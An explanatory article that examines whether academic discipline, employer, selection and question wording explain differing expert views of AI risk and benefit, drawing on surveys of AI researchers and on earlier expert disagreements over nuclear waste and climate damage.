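# How disciplinary background shapes views of advanced AI as a benefit or a hazard

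## What a field of training could change in a judgement about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, reading a medical scan or writing a computer program. "Advanced AI" has no fixed definition, but most writers use it for the most capable current systems and those that may follow, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most cognitive work. Informed people disagree about where this leads, and their views often seem to differ by academic field. Economists tend to discuss productivity, wages and growth. Some computer scientists and philosophers discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sociologists and legal scholars are more likely to raise discrimination, surveillance or the power of a few companies.

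Training may partly determine whether someone sees AI as a benefit or a hazard, but a list of optimistic economists and worried philosophers does not establish this. A field can be correlated with an opinion for several reasons, and only some of them involve what its members learned there. Two fields can also differ clearly on average even when most of the disagreement is within each field.

### Discipline, employer and other labels

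A person's discipline is the academic field they trained or publish in. Their sector is the kind of employer they work for, such as a university, company, government or think tank. Someone with a doctorate in economics who moves from a university to a central bank or an AI company changes sector but not discipline. Surveys often confuse the two, and comparing "academics" with "industry" reveals little about differences between fields.

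The label "AI expert" adds to the confusion because it doesn't specify a person's discipline or sector. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed "AI scientists" in March and April 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These were corresponding authors at US institutions with at least one AI-related paper from 2010 to 2020. The 2,352 respondents could name several fields. Only 48.4% named computer and information science, while 27.7% named engineering, 19.1% the medical sciences, and 15.2% the social, behavioural and economic sciences. University faculty made up 62.8% of the sample and industry scientists and engineers 16.5%, so an average across the whole group mixes sectors as well as disciplines.

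Views of AI also vary with age and gender. In Bao's survey, older respondents saw slightly less risk in AI, and men saw slightly more benefit than other respondents did. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers, found that 8% of the women and 4% of the men gave bias as their main worry. A discipline with few women or many senior professors could therefore appear to have distinctive views for reasons unrelated to its subject.

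Social movements can also shape views of AI. Effective altruism, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, has drawn people from philosophy, economics and computer science, and many of them rank catastrophic AI among the world's largest problems. A philosopher who fears extinction from AI may have acquired that fear from the movement rather than from studying philosophy. To isolate the effect of discipline, a researcher would have to compare people from different fields who share an employer type, age, gender and set of affiliations, which would require a large sample and a long questionnaire.

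### Five routes from a field to an opinion

Suppose a gap between two fields survives all of that. It could still have come about in at least five ways.

People may already hold their opinions about AI when they choose a field. Students who fear that machines will escape human control have a reason to go into AI safety research, and those who find the idea silly have a reason to stay out, so the field can end up with many worried people even if its courses didn't make them worry. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins or who answers a survey rather than from what the group does to its members. Bao sent one survey invitation and three reminders, and about 8% of those contacted replied. The people who replied only after the last reminder included more engineers and fewer social scientists than those who replied at once, so willingness to answer questions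 about AI and society seems to vary by field.

When people say that a discipline shapes views of AI, most have its training in mind. Students learn from their teachers a set of methods, a sense of what counts as evidence, and a reference class, which is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to make a starting estimate. Someone who groups AI with electricity and the personal computer will start by expecting gradual change, while someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species will start with a much more pessimistic estimate. Training also shapes what people choose to measure. Economists typically forecast growth and employment, and extinction doesn't fit naturally into either. Bao cites a study of nanotechnology by Bertoldo and colleagues (2016) that is consistent with an effect of training. The scientists in it largely agreed about the benefits but differed over the risks.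 Physicists and chemists thought that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists rated the two about equally. The toxicologists' view is unsurprising, since they spend years learning how substances injure living things, but people who already worry about poisons may also be more likely to take up toxicology.

A field also affects which arguments and systems a person comes across. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors to consider the good and bad social effects of their work, as Bao recounts. Unlike most chemists, researchers who submit papers there have therefore had to think about the question at least once. In Bao's data on news exposure, respondents who paid one standard deviation more attention to political news saw about 0.16 standard deviations more risk in AI, the strongest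 association with perceived risk of any factor in the analysis. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) The influence could run the other way, since worried people may follow the news more closely. Bao expected contact with other disciplines to go with more perceived risk, but respondents who had collaborated across more areas saw slightly less.

Careers and money give people a stake in whether AI is judged a benefit or a hazard. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is a difference between sectors, but it can be mistaken for a difference between disciplines wherever a field sends many of its graduates to AI companies. Such stakes do not always favour optimism, since a researcher whose grants depend on AI being dangerous has an interest too.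 The firm researchers in the same survey were also more likely than the rest to name hype as their main worry.

Finally, two people may be judging different things. A sociologist who studies the software a hospital uses today and a philosopher who asks about a machine that outperforms every human both call their subject "AI", so their answers can differ without conflicting. A questionnaire can also limit what respondents judge without anyone noticing. Bao asked how likely AI was to bring about ten outcomes, among them a stronger US economy, better health, lost jobs and threats to personal liberty. Extinction was not on the list, so respondents who feared it had nowhere to record that fear. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, and answers varied with the kind of AI respondents had in mind. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable gave existential risk or the control of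 AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

The right response depends on which route is at work. If two fields are answering different questions, a better-worded question should shrink the gap. If each has heard only its own arguments, hearing the other's should help. Neither remedy does much about selection or stakes, so whoever assembles an advisory panel has to balance its membership instead. The route also affects how much weight an opinion deserves. Toxicologists' greater worry about a substance is evidence about the substance if it comes from knowing more about injury, but it mostly reflects their temperament if anxious people are more likely to become toxicologists.

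### The certainty trough

Closeness to a technology may also change how sure people are, whatever they think of it. In the best-known account, *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued that confidence in a technology does not rise steadily with closeness to it. He considered it an oversimplification to expect the people nearest to a technology to have the most confidence in it and the ignorant to fear it.

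MacKenzie's main case was the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Uncertainty is fairly high among the engineers and testers, who know how many assumptions go into an accuracy figure. It is lowest among people who rely on the figure without having produced it, and highest among people who are hostile to the missile programme or committed to a rival weapon. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge, the dip in the middle is the "trough", where certainty is greatest. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), gives Barry Goldwater as an example of the last group. Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964, belonged to the camp that wanted more spending on bombers, and he made the doubtful accuracy of missiles a campaign issue.

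The same post contains the fair objection that the curve's horizontal axis measures more than one thing. Engineers and users differ in their distance from the tests, but Goldwater differed from both in his politics, and an officer's doubts might depend on his branch of the military. It would be safer to treat the right-hand side of the curve as a finding about opponents rather than distance.

Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, points out that work on a climate model takes place at many sites, and that it is hard to tell who produces the knowledge and who uses it. Lahsen also found that some modellers were less able than some users to see the shortcomings of their own models. People who work closely with a model may become attached to it as well as knowledgeable about it, so their doubts may not always be the best guide to what is wrong. A given amount of doubt also does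 not lead to any particular policy. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare quote MacKenzie's remark that people used the same uncertainty about guidance systems to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for larger warheads.

If the trough applies to AI, the people who train a model should be less sure of what it can do than the managers who buy it or the analysts who base forecasts on its published test scores. O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude that researchers closest to AI are indeed more uncertain. Their results do not quite establish this, because they found a wide range of worries among researchers, and people who disagree with each other can all be confident in their own views. A proper test would ask people at several distances from the technology the same question, and how sure they were of their answers. It would also have to record distance separately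 from discipline, since a computer scientist might only use a finished model, while a linguist who designs tests for it helps to produce the knowledge about it.

### When averages differ but fields predict little

Suppose that people in two fields of equal size estimate the chance of some AI catastrophe. The average estimate is 10% in the first field and 6% in the second, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points within each. Headline writers would report that people in the first field see the danger as two-thirds greater.

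Variance, the square of the standard deviation, allows a more exact statement, because it splits into two parts that add up to the total. Between-group variance is the spread of opinion that group averages explain. Within-group variance is the spread left among members of the same group. The overall average here is 8%, and each field's average lies 2 points from it:

- between groups: ½ × (10 − 8)² + ½ × (6 − 8)² = 4
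- within groups: 15² = 225
- share between groups: 4 / (4 + 225) = 4/229, or about 1.7%

Field of training accounts for under 2% of the variance in opinion. If a stranger's field is unknown, the best guess at their answer is 8%, which will typically miss by 15.1 points. Knowing the field changes the best guess to 10% or 6%, depending on the field, and reduces the typical miss only to 15 points. The two fields' averages would have to be 30 points apart for field to account for half of the variance.

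The gap can still be real. With 1,000 respondents in each field, a difference of 4 points would be about six times its standard error, far too large to put down to chance. It could also matter in practice. Individual differences largely cancel in an average, so field can predict a group's average view fairly well even if it predicts one person's view poorly. A government that consulted a hundred members of one field would probably get a noticeably higher average figure than if it had consulted a hundred members of the other.

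In a survey, Bao averaged each respondent's likelihood ratings into one score for perceived risk and one for perceived benefit. Bao then added groups of factors to a statistical model one after another and recorded how much more of the variance each group explained.

| Factors, in order of entry | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's score on the other scale | 0.8% | 0.8% |
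| Age and gender | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Values (political leaning, attitudes to scientific authority) | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention to political and science news | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Field and interdisciplinary collaboration | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All factors together | 10.2% | 11.8% |

Field and collaboration together explained less than 1% of the variation in either risk or benefit scores. Social scientists and computer scientists did not reliably differ on either score. Life scientists scored about 0.15 points lower than computer scientists on both 1-to-7 scales.

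These figures may understate the effect of field. Bao entered field last, so it was credited only with variance that the earlier factors had not explained. If social scientists lean further left than engineers and left-leaning people see more risk, the resulting difference between the fields counts as an effect of values. Everyone in the sample had also published on AI, so the biologists in it are probably more like computer scientists than most biologists are. Bao counted anyone who named computer science along with another field as a computer scientist, and left out the arts and humanities, including philosophers, who are prominent in the debate about extinction. Even so, all the factors in the table together left almost 90% of the variance unexplained.

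### Telling training from selection

Bao and O'Donovan and colleagues each questioned their respondents once. A single survey can show that two fields differ, but not whether their members already differed before they joined.

To separate selection from later changes, researchers could question the same students of economics and computer science in their first week and then every year or two into their careers. If the newcomers already differ by 4 points and the gap never widens, selection explains it. If they start with similar views and then diverge, something happened after they entered. Students who dislike the prevailing view may leave, which would widen the gap without anyone changing their mind, so the researchers must keep questioning those who leave. AI also changes from year to year, and a shift that appears in every field at once probably reflects news about AI.

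If a university uses a lottery to fill a course that has more applicants than places, the winners and losers wanted the same training and differ only in whether they got it. A later difference in their views of AI would be good evidence that the course affected those views.

Even then, a change in people's views after they enter a field could come from training, exposure or stakes. Experiments can isolate exposure. In the same survey, Bao assigned respondents to read a message about working with social scientists from either their own group or outside it, a placebo text, or nothing. The experiment tested whether the message affected their willingness to use social science in AI research, but the same design would work with arguments about catastrophe or economic growth. To isolate stakes, researchers could follow people who move between a university and an AI company, because their training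 stays the same while their employer changes. However, people who accept a company's offer may already have thought well of the company.

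## Nuclear waste and climate damage, judged by scientists of different fields

Researchers surveying views of AI rarely ask people from clearly separate fields the same question. Some did so for two older hazards, nuclear waste and climate change, though such work was uncommon there too. A newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists (1995) compared the behaviour of different disciplines on shared issues to that of cats and dogs, and said sociologists of science seemed hardly to have studied this behaviour.

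### Nuclear waste

*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers by field of research. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general, objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent, and wanted stricter environmental management. On some issues, such as which public problems deserved priority, opinion also varied among the life scientists or among the physical scientists.

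These differences between fields were statistically significant at the 5% level, but in a sample this large even small differences can be significant. If half the respondents had been life scientists, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation would have reached significance, with field accounting for roughly 0.4% of the variance. The actual gaps may have been much wider, but significance alone cannot establish that.

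Independently of field, scientists in universities and in state and local government tended to see greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, since scientists comfortable with nuclear power may have been more willing to work for private laboratories.

Political ideology is harder to rule out. *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) hypothesised that worry about new technologies among some elite groups was partly a stand-in for ideological criticism of American society. If the life scientists were further to the left than the engineers, politics could explain some of the gap between the fields, even after controlling for employer.

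Familiarity could also explain the difference over nuclear waste, since biologists study the tissue that radiation injures and engineers study the containers meant to keep it in. It explains less well why life scientists objected more to imposing risk without consent, which is a moral position rather than an estimate of harm. The breadth of the pattern suggests that values also influenced the scientists' views, although scientists may acquire values from their training as well as bring them to it.

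### Eighteen estimates of climate damage

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, built DICE, a widely used model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In the early 1990s he interviewed 19 experts about that damage. In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he described enormous differences among their estimates and between disciplines, particularly between natural scientists and mainstream economists.

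The panel consisted of ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. Nordhaus was a member, and eight of the economists worked mainly outside environmental economics. He gave everyone the same three warming scenarios: 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. For each, they estimated how much the warming would reduce the world's total output. They gave a middle estimate, a low one with what they thought was a 10% chance that the loss would be smaller, and a high one with a 10% chance that it would be larger.

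Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reprinted the individual answers to two of the scenarios, along with averages by field. These are the averages of the middle estimates:

| Group | Loss of world output, 3°C by 2090 | Loss of world output, 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
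| All 18 who answered | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists expected about nine times the loss that the mainstream group did at 3°C, and about ten times at 6°C. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) states that the scientists expected damages 30 times as large as the economists did. However, the passage it quotes from Nordhaus is about the potential for a "calamitous outcome", and the thirtyfold figure does not match the averages for expected losses.

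Very few people produced this gap. One of the three natural scientists refused to answer, and the group's averages match the answers of exactly two respondents, who expected losses of 21% and 5% at 3°C. The environmental economists' apparent position in the middle must come mostly from one person's answer of 16.3%, because nobody else apart from the two natural scientists put the loss above 3%. Keen and colleagues deduced that the three people who expected losses above 3% were the three climate scientists, but the reprinted answers show that this cannot be right.

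By the variance calculation used in the previous section, whether a respondent was a natural scientist accounts for about 37% of the variance in the 18 answers for 3°C, compared with the less than 1% that field and collaboration explained in Bao's survey of AI scientists. Without the one respondent who answered 21%, the share falls to about 3%. The panel is therefore evidence that some well-informed people disagreed greatly, but it can't be used to measure how far the two professions differed.

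Discounting, which means giving future losses less weight than present ones, cannot explain the disagreement. Nordhaus asked how much output the world would lose in a given year, so respondents' answers did not depend on how much weight they gave to losses in 2090.

A better explanation is that respondents disagreed about which losses money can replace. If extra income can make up for losing a forest, a growing economy can absorb a lot of ecological damage. One economist on the panel dismissed the value of species existing for their own sake, saying "I don't care about ants except for drugs." Another respondent warned that the loss of genetic potential could substantially lower incomes in the tropics. Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected greater total damage tended to place more of it outside the standard national accounts, which cover goods and services but not the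 loss of species. Their comparison left out the four most extreme respondents and so included at most one natural scientist. The pattern therefore mostly reflects disagreement among economists and other social scientists, which suggests that people within a field also differ over which losses are replaceable.

Familiarity probably mattered as well, because each side knew a different part of the problem. The natural scientist who declined to answer had spent a career studying atmospheric dynamics, and marvelled that economists could turn one global temperature into an estimate of economic loss. Economists knew how often societies adapt when prices change, and were used to dividing the economy into sectors. In 1991 Nordhaus had estimated that about 87% of American output came from sectors that climate change would barely affect, such as manufacturing and finance.

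Keen and colleagues attribute the acceptance of that assumption to economists' training. Many economists learn Milton Friedman's principle of judging a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions, so a referee might let an implausible assumption pass. This is a specific account of how a discipline could shape a judgement about risk, but Keen and colleagues are hostile critics and did not test it on any economists. Friedman's principle is also a poor defence of a damage estimate for 2090, since nobody can yet check the prediction.

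Most respondents, even among those who expected little damage, thought that a bad surprise was more likely than a good one. Roughgarden and Schneider examined 36 sets of low, middle and high estimates, two from each respondent, and in 27 of them the high estimate was further from the middle one than the low estimate was.

The damage curve in the original DICE model resembled the one that Roughgarden and Schneider derived from the mainstream group's estimates. When they substituted the natural scientists' estimates, the model's recommended carbon tax rose about sixfold. Nordhaus had used the survey in his own sensitivity analysis, but he took a trimmed mean, leaving out the three highest and three lowest answers. This excluded every natural scientist, though trimming is a reasonable precaution against careless or eccentric answers.

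### Whether the gap lasted

Two decades later, *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) reported a much larger comparison. In March and April 2016, Pindyck, an economist at MIT, contacted 6,833 people who had written highly cited publications on climate change. About 1,000 replied, and about 9% of those contacted gave usable answers. Respondents classified their own expertise as mainly economics, mainly climate science or both, so the groups are based on self-declared specialisms, not degrees.

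The social cost of carbon is the harm, in dollars, from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists usually calculate it by adding one tonne of emissions to a model such as DICE. Pindyck instead asked people for the probability that climate change would lower world output in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and for the emissions path that would prevent a loss of 20% or more. He then divided the value of preventing such a loss by the total emissions cut required. This gives an average cost per tonne without requiring anyone to agree on how warming causes the damage.

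| Average answer or estimate | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely loss of world output, 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Most likely loss of world output, 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Cost per tonne, calculated for each person and then averaged | $174 | $316 |
| Cost per tonne, one curve per group, extreme losses least likely | $149 | $200 |
| Cost per tonne, one curve per group, intermediate | $262 | $260 |
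| Cost per tonne, one curve per group, extreme losses most likely | $348 | $270 |

Calculated person by person, the climate scientists' cost is about 1.8 times the economists'. For the last three rows, Pindyck fitted a single probability curve to all the answers in each group, and the gap shrank, vanished or reversed depending on how much probability the curve gave to extreme losses. The difference between the two fields is therefore less robust than it appears from the headline averages.

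Pindyck applied a discount rate of 3% to everyone, so discounting does not explain the person-by-person gap either. The recommended rates were also similar, averaging 2.7% among economists and 3.1% among climate scientists. The economists' lower rate gives future damage slightly more weight and may account for part of the reversal, because the group figures use each group's own average rate. Most of the spread in the individual figures came from disagreement about the probability of large losses. Respondents' most likely loss for 2066 ranged from 2% to 30%, and the cost per tonne varied widely within both groups.

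Some of that disagreement may have come from how respondents understood the questions. Pindyck told them to count indirect harms, such as ruined ecosystems and social unrest, as lost output. He acknowledged that some may not have done so and that non-economists might not know what output includes. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. He could not compare those who replied with those who did not, because he had promised confidentiality.

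The gap in expected losses was 1.4 to 1 in Pindyck's survey, compared with about 9 to 1 in Nordhaus's. But Pindyck surveyed economists who had written influential work on climate change, whereas most of Nordhaus's specialised in something else. The closest match in Nordhaus's panel is the environmental economists, whose average was about half that of the natural scientists. Pindyck's gap is only modestly smaller than that 2 to 1 gap, which is based on just a few people. Pindyck also didn't specify an amount of warming, so his respondents could differ about the climate as well as about the damage.

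Economists in general may have become more worried, but the later evidence does not compare them with natural scientists. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists with doctorates to take a survey, and the 738 who responded widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century were likely to justify the costs. Economists still disagree about the size of the damage. *Meta-emulation* (2025), which draws on 14,152 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, argues that the central estimate is too pessimistic, while Keen and colleagues argue that economists have severely underestimated the harm.

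### From physical hazards to AI

Expertise in how a hazard arises doesn't push opinion in a fixed direction. The physicists and engineers who knew most about the source of the danger from nuclear waste were less worried than the life scientists, but those who knew most about the source of climate damage were the more worried group. One difference is that engineers build reactors, while climate scientists don't build coal plants. Many AI researchers are closer to the engineers because they make the technology whose risks they are judging, so the employer effect in Barke and Jenkins-Smith's study is especially relevant.

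Nordhaus also fixed the warming at 3°C and asked only about its consequences, so his respondents could not be disagreeing about how hot the world would get. This is much harder to do with AI. Warming can be stated in degrees, and physicists can measure how carbon dioxide traps heat or how quickly radioactive waste decays, but no established relationship connects an AI system's test scores to a given amount of harm. If a computer scientist and a philosopher assign different probabilities to an AI catastrophe, they may be disagreeing about how capable AI will become, what it would do or how well people would respond. A survey could describe a particular system and ask everyone to assume that it exists, which would reduce the first disagreement but leave the other two.

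However, Nordhaus's panel did not come close to agreeing, even though the physics had been measured. Their middle estimates of the loss from the same 3°C of warming ranged from zero to 21%, because it was hard to predict how ecosystems and societies would react. Judgements about AI involve the same difficulty, plus uncertainty about the technology itself. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values influence scientists particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. If that is right, values should influence forecasts of AI catastrophe at least as much as they influenced judgements about nuclear waste, and it will be even harder to attribute a difference between two fields to what their members know.

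## What AI researchers say when asked about benefits and risks

In 2024 two teams each surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers, and their best-known results come from different questions. One survey asked what worried researchers most about AI, and only 3.4% named existential risk. The other asked for the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, and the median estimate was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave that figure or a higher one. The same person could honestly have given both answers, by putting the chance at 10% but worrying more about something else.

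### The worry that comes first

The 3.4% comes from the University College London survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and published in March 2026. They collected 43,325 recent papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing from an online archive and emailed 99,516 of their authors. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4,260 usable responses represent 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The sample included scientists who apply AI and social scientists who study it, but the team analysed the worries by gender, sector and attitudes, not by field.

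Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. The 87% includes people who saw the two as equal, so it overstates enthusiasm for AI. When the Office for National Statistics asked the UK public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Researchers and the public chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

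The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). No worry was widely shared, so existential risk, at 3.4%, still had about a third of the top answer's share.

The ranking depends partly on how the team divided the categories. They counted alignment and control (whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control) separately from existential risk, at 4.0%, and loss of human agency at 1.0%. The three together come to at most 8.4%, since some answers may have fallen into more than one category. But worries about use can be grouped too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Under any reasonable grouping, more researchers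 worried about what people would do with AI than about losing control of it.

Differences between sectors were small and inconsistent. Researchers in firms named hype more often than others (7% against 4%), but they also named lost jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Hardly any of them named environmental harm, compared with 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations.

Belief in AGI was associated with larger differences. About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed named existential risk or loss of control more often and hype much less often (2% against 10%), and they were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were presumably both more fearful and more eager because great harms and great benefits both require the technology to work.

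### Probabilities of extinction

AI Impacts, a research organisation focused on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues completed in October 2023. The questions were nearly identical to those in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so answers from different years are reasonably comparable.

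The most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Reporting the answers as probabilities of extinction alone overstates the risk of extinction, because a respondent might think people are much more likely to survive without power than to die out. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models. As Kauk notes, their answers are not independent judgements, since the models probably learned from text that included published polls of experts.

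The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more.

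The doubling of the median may exaggerate how much opinion changed. Just 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median barely reached that figure. People usually give probabilities in round numbers, and if many chose 5% and many others 10%, a few respondents switching from 5% to 10% would be enough to double the median. The share giving at least 10% is a steadier measure, and by that measure researchers were split almost evenly.

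Researchers at the companies building the most capable systems were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. This makes the survey a poor test of the certainty trough. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, covers interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Such interviews cannot easily fill the gap in the survey. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented and that those who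 agreed mostly had something to say.

### Why the results are compatible

A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 90% chance that people will seriously misuse it. If AI Impacts asks her for a probability of extinction, she will answer 5%. If O'Donovan's team asks for her main worry, she may well answer misuse, which she considers much more likely and can already see happening. The same beliefs would make her look worried about extinction in her first answer and unconcerned about it in her second.

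In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) therefore held both views.

The imaginary researcher's answers are still a little odd. If she ranked dangers by probability times harm, misuse would come first only if it did more than one-eighteenth as much harm as extinction, or more than 400 million deaths if she counted deaths alone. She is probably ranking worries by how likely or how near they are, or by what she can do about them. She may also not fully believe her 5%, and may have given it only because somebody asked for a number. Neither team asked the same people for both a probability and their main worry, so it is hard to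 tell which explanation is more common.

### Wording, sponsors and missing replies

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities reveals little about the diversity or uncertainty among them and gives them no way to express other concerns. They also point out the organisation's focus on existential risk.

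AI Impacts' own data support the criticism about prediction. In the 2024 round, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2098. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view. Portfolio notes that the survey team is unsure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. If a change of wording can move a date by half a century, 10% is not a precise measure of how likely researchers think extinction is.

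The complaint about diversity is less convincing, because individual probabilities show disagreement directly. About half of the researchers gave less than 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. Reports that quote only the median hide this disagreement, but that is a fault in the reporting.

Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, replied to critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the methods are, and accepts that the brief write-up of the 2022 survey may be partly to blame. In the 2023 round, her team checked whether some groups were more likely to take part than others, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about characteristics the team could observe in people who did not reply, but it can't rule out that people who already feared extinction were more willing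 to answer.

The London team's question is limited too, because it allowed only one worry. A category with 3.4% of answers could be the second choice of very few people or of half the sample. The team also did not define AGI when they asked whether it was inevitable. They cite another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This can be consistent with 51% calling AGI inevitable in the London survey, since someone could expect AGI to arrive eventually by another method.

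Both teams have views about which risks deserve attention. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, conclude that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. An organiser's interests or funding matter to the results mainly if they influence the questions or who chooses to answer, so it is worth estimating how much a skewed set of respondents could distort the results.

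If researchers who gave extinction a probability of 10% or more were twice as likely as others to answer the AI Impacts survey, the true share holding that view would be about 34%, not 51%. If researchers who worried most about existential risk were only half as likely as others to answer the London survey, their true share would be about 6.6%, not 3.4%. Even with biases this strong, about a third of researchers would give extinction a substantial probability, and only a small minority would name existential risk as their main worry.

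### High risks and high benefits together

Bao used latent class analysis to group AI scientists who gave similar patterns of ratings to four benefits and four risks. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, thought that both the benefits and the risks were likely. A single question about whether benefits outweigh risks would not distinguish these scientists from anyone who expected little of either.

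Bao later published a version of the analysis with Calice and Brossard (2025). The article's figures, as O'Donovan and colleagues report them, appear below beside those from the original analysis.

| Profile | AI scientists, original analysis | AI scientists, 2025 article | US public, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risks and high benefits | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| High benefits, lower risks | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
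| High risks, lower benefits | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Middling on both | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Low on both | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group barely changed in size, but the share of sceptics more than halved and the middle group tripled. The boundaries between the groups depend on the statistical model, so the 41% is more reliable than the rest of the column.

The average ratings explain why twice as many scientists as members of the public saw both high risks and high benefits. On a scale from 1 to 7, scientists rated the chance that AI would strengthen the US economy at 5.2, compared with 3.7 among the public. For better health, the ratings were 5.3 and 4.0. The two groups' ratings of the four risks differed by no more than 0.2 points. The scientists were about as worried as the public but more hopeful, as the London team also found. Bao collected the scientists' answers in 2022,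 two years after the public's, so some of the difference may reflect changes in AI over that time.

Scientists who thought AI would be beneficial did not usually want to put speed ahead of safety. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. Even the group that saw high benefits and lower risks averaged 2.7, slightly toward disagreement.

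The life scientists' slightly lower scores for both risk and benefit also showed in their profiles. Their odds of being in the group that rated both low, rather than the group that rated both high, were about 2.4 times those of computer scientists. They may have expected AI to bring less change.

### Knowing the arguments for concern

Some researchers may be unworried because they have not come across the arguments for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined this possibility in a survey of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The experts had either taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the area for at least a year. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied.

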